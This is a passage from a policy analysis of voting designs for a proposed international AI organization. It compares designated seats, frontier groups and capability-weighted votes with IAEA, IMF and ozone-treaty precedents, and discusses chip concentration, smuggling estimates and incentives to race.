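The board's powers would therefore have to be limited to decisions on which the frontier states could accept being outvoted. They could probably accept a report they disliked, or a technical standard that governments were free to ignore. They would be less likely to accept an order to stop training a model or a demand to let foreign inspectors into a company's data centre.

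The United States and China would often vote against each other, as they do over Iran at the IAEA. Their votes would then cancel out and the other members would decide. Designated seats therefore give the rest of the world more influence than any of the weighted rules above, so small states should like them, but the two frontier states might not.

### A frontier group and a group for everyone else

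Under a double majority, a proposal would need a majority in a frontier group and another among the remaining members. If the frontier group had only two states, either could block a proposal alone, whereas in a group of three a state would need one other to join it.

If the United States and China are the only states in the group, each has a veto, but they also need the votes of 96 of the other 191 members, so they can't impose a decision on the world as A and B could. These requirements make deadlock more likely. If every country voted by tossing a coin, one proposal in eight would pass, compared with one in two under a simple majority of all members. Deadlock over an AI limit would protect companies if they may continue until members agree to stop them.

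Adding a third state would remove both vetoes, and nearly a quarter of the coin-toss proposals would pass. But the third state would have as much power in the group as the United States or China, despite having perhaps a twentieth of the capability. If it were an American ally such as South Korea, China could expect to lose most of the votes it cared about and would have little reason to prefer this arrangement to ordinary majority voting.

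A wider group could include countries that supply the AI industry. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips, and Japan supplies other machines and materials. When the IAEA was founded, Belgium made a similar claim to inclusion based on its uranium.

| Frontier group | Votes for a majority | Can the US or China block alone? | Who could outvote both? |
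|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 2 | Yes | Nobody |
| US, China and one other | 2 | No | Nobody |
| US, China, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | 3 | No | The three suppliers |
| The same five and Taiwan | 4 | No | The four suppliers |

In the larger frontier groups, countries that build few leading models could outvote China and the United States, which build most of them. The chip suppliers have real leverage. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States. But that exposure would make China more suspicious of a group in which suppliers, most of them American allies, had a majority. The founders could require every majority to include both China and the United States, which would restore the mutual veto and leave the suppliers with a smaller role.

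Taiwan has the strongest claim to a seat of any supplier but the least chance of getting one, because UN bodies exclude it and China regards it as part of its own territory. Governments already faced this problem when they prepared the IAEA's founding conference in 1956, and Mayhew notes that they argued repeatedly over whether to invite the government in Taipei or the one in Beijing.

There are partial ways around this. The WTO admits customs territories as well as states, which is how Taiwan is a member. The IAEA still inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan, although Taiwan lost its membership in the early 1970s. An AI organization could therefore probably arrange to check chip shipments from Taiwan without giving it a vote. But Taiwan would then have to follow rules it had no part in making, and it might refuse just when its cooperation mattered most.

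### Whether AI is more concentrated than the precedents

The founders of the older organizations also had to deal with a few dominant states. The figures below for weapons and CFCs are rough.

| Field | What is counted | Largest state | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, since 2022 | Destination of chips | 72% | 82% |
| AI, 2025 | Notable models | 53% | 84% |
| Nuclear technology, 1957 | Warheads | About 90% | Nearly 100% |
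| IMF, 1945 | Quotas agreed at Bretton Woods | 31% | 46% |
| Ozone, 1987 | Production of CFCs | About 30% | About 40% |

AI is much more concentrated than money was at the IMF's founding. Governments at Bretton Woods agreed on quotas of $8.8 billion, with $2.75 billion for the United States and $1.3 billion for Britain. With basic votes added, the American quota carried about 28 per cent of the votes. The American share rose somewhat because the Soviet Union never took up its quota, but it was still well short of a majority.

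AI capability is also more concentrated than CFC production was in 1987. The countries of the European Community together made more CFCs than the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own industries, and the chemistry was simple enough for China and India to build factories. As with AI, private companies did most of the production in the West. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply.

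Nuclear weapons were more concentrated than AI is now. In 1957 the United States had several thousand warheads, the Soviet Union several hundred and Britain a few dozen at most. Other states also took longer to follow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain seven years after. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have followed after an average of seven months. Civil nuclear technology was more widely spread than weapons. Britain had opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, and Belgium, Canada and South Africa controlled important sources of uranium.

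AI is more concentrated than two of the three precedents, and production of its most advanced chips is more concentrated than anything in the table except warheads. This is a reason to be wary of weighted votes, which worked at the IMF partly because the largest member began with under a third of the votes and needed partners. The IAEA's founders faced a distribution even more lopsided than today's AI industry and gave each seat one vote. They could do so because the agency had no say over the weapons in which the great powers' lead was largest. But an AI organization would probably want a say over the same systems in which the frontier states lead.

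### Rankings that change and models that spread

One objection is that any ranking will be wrong by the time it takes effect. According to Bloomberg's figures, the American lead in model performance fell from 15 per cent to 3 per cent during 2026, but it may well grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and efforts to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' output.

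Chip shares have moved in the opposite direction from performance. The five American companies' share of the world's capacity rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, while the Chinese share shrank. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. An automatic update in 2026 would therefore have given China many more votes if it were based on test scores, but probably fewer if it were based on chips.

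The best reply is that the same two countries have led throughout. That is a good defence of designated seats and a frontier group, but it doesn't support proportional weights.

A second problem is that capability spreads. Chinese companies in particular release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

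Either way, a capability that only a few companies have may be available almost everywhere within a year. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A state with no AI industry or a criminal group could have built the same attacks. On this view, it makes little sense to reserve power for the states at the frontier.

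But a few companies in two countries still decide whether to release such a model. Once the files are public, no vote can recall them, so an organization could do most to prevent harm in the months before release, and it would need the United States and China for that. Running a model for millions of users, or training a better one, also still takes a great many chips.

This reply applies much better to the development of new models than to the misuse of existing ones. Police and regulators in every country have to deal with models that are already public, and a frontier state's vote helps them very little. Equal votes seem more suitable for that work.

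### Figures that governments can hide

Secrecy makes any count of AI capability less reliable. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most demanding models.

China's figures are harder still to check. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats China's known clusters as a minimum because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s have been smuggled in. Trade records hint that some pass through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI also points out that even a perfect count of the chips inside China would miss the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

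Outsiders still know a fair amount about chips, because a few companies make and sell nearly all of them, customs offices record many of the shipments, and a large data centre is hard to hide. China would also fall short of the 15 per cent needed for a veto at the IMF's threshold on any of the current smuggling estimates. Together, smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies own would give it about 6 per cent of the world total on the lowest estimate and about 12 per cent on the highest.

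Governments would be less willing to accept a research group's estimates if votes depended on them. They might hide chips to avoid limits or overstate their holdings to gain influence. The organization could discourage both by counting only the chips that a government declares and opens to inspection, and by charging dues in proportion to that count. A government would then get no votes for chips it hid and would owe higher dues if it overstated its total.

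### Whether votes would reward a race

The most serious objection to allocating votes by AI capability, both moral and practical, is that it would reward countries for developing AI quickly. Many people want an AI organization because they think countries are developing AI too fast.

The incentive to acquire more chips would be strongest for states just below a voting threshold. A small country would gain nothing useful by going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the world's chips. But if votes followed the destination of chips, China would have about 10 per cent and could reach the 15 per cent needed for a veto by raising its share by half, perhaps with some stockpiling before each review. The United States would therefore have a reason to keep China below 15 per cent, by tightening export controls or by building faster itself.

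Defenders of weighting can reply that this hardly matters beside the other rewards. That is surely right about companies, whose capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and isn't meant to win votes in an international organization. The reply is less convincing about governments, which decide on export controls and subsidies and have fought for years at the IMF over fractions of a percentage point of voting power.

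A better reply is that the founders can choose what the weights reward. They could base the weights on capabilities at a date before the negotiations began, so that no state gained by building more. The Seabed Authority used a fixed date when it reserved a seat for whichever state had the largest economy in November 1994. The founders could also leave the most dangerous capabilities out of the count, as the Philippines did in 1995 when its proposed criteria for the IAEA omitted the ability to make nuclear weapons.

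A fixed date makes the problem of changing rankings worse. Weights that never change give states no reason to race, but they soon go out of date. Updating them to follow capability closely would keep them accurate but reward whoever builds fastest. Reserving seats for the United States and China by name would avoid most of this conflict, because neither could gain a second seat by building more. A third country would still have a reason to race if it could earn a seat by catching up, and a reason to stay out of the organization if it could not.
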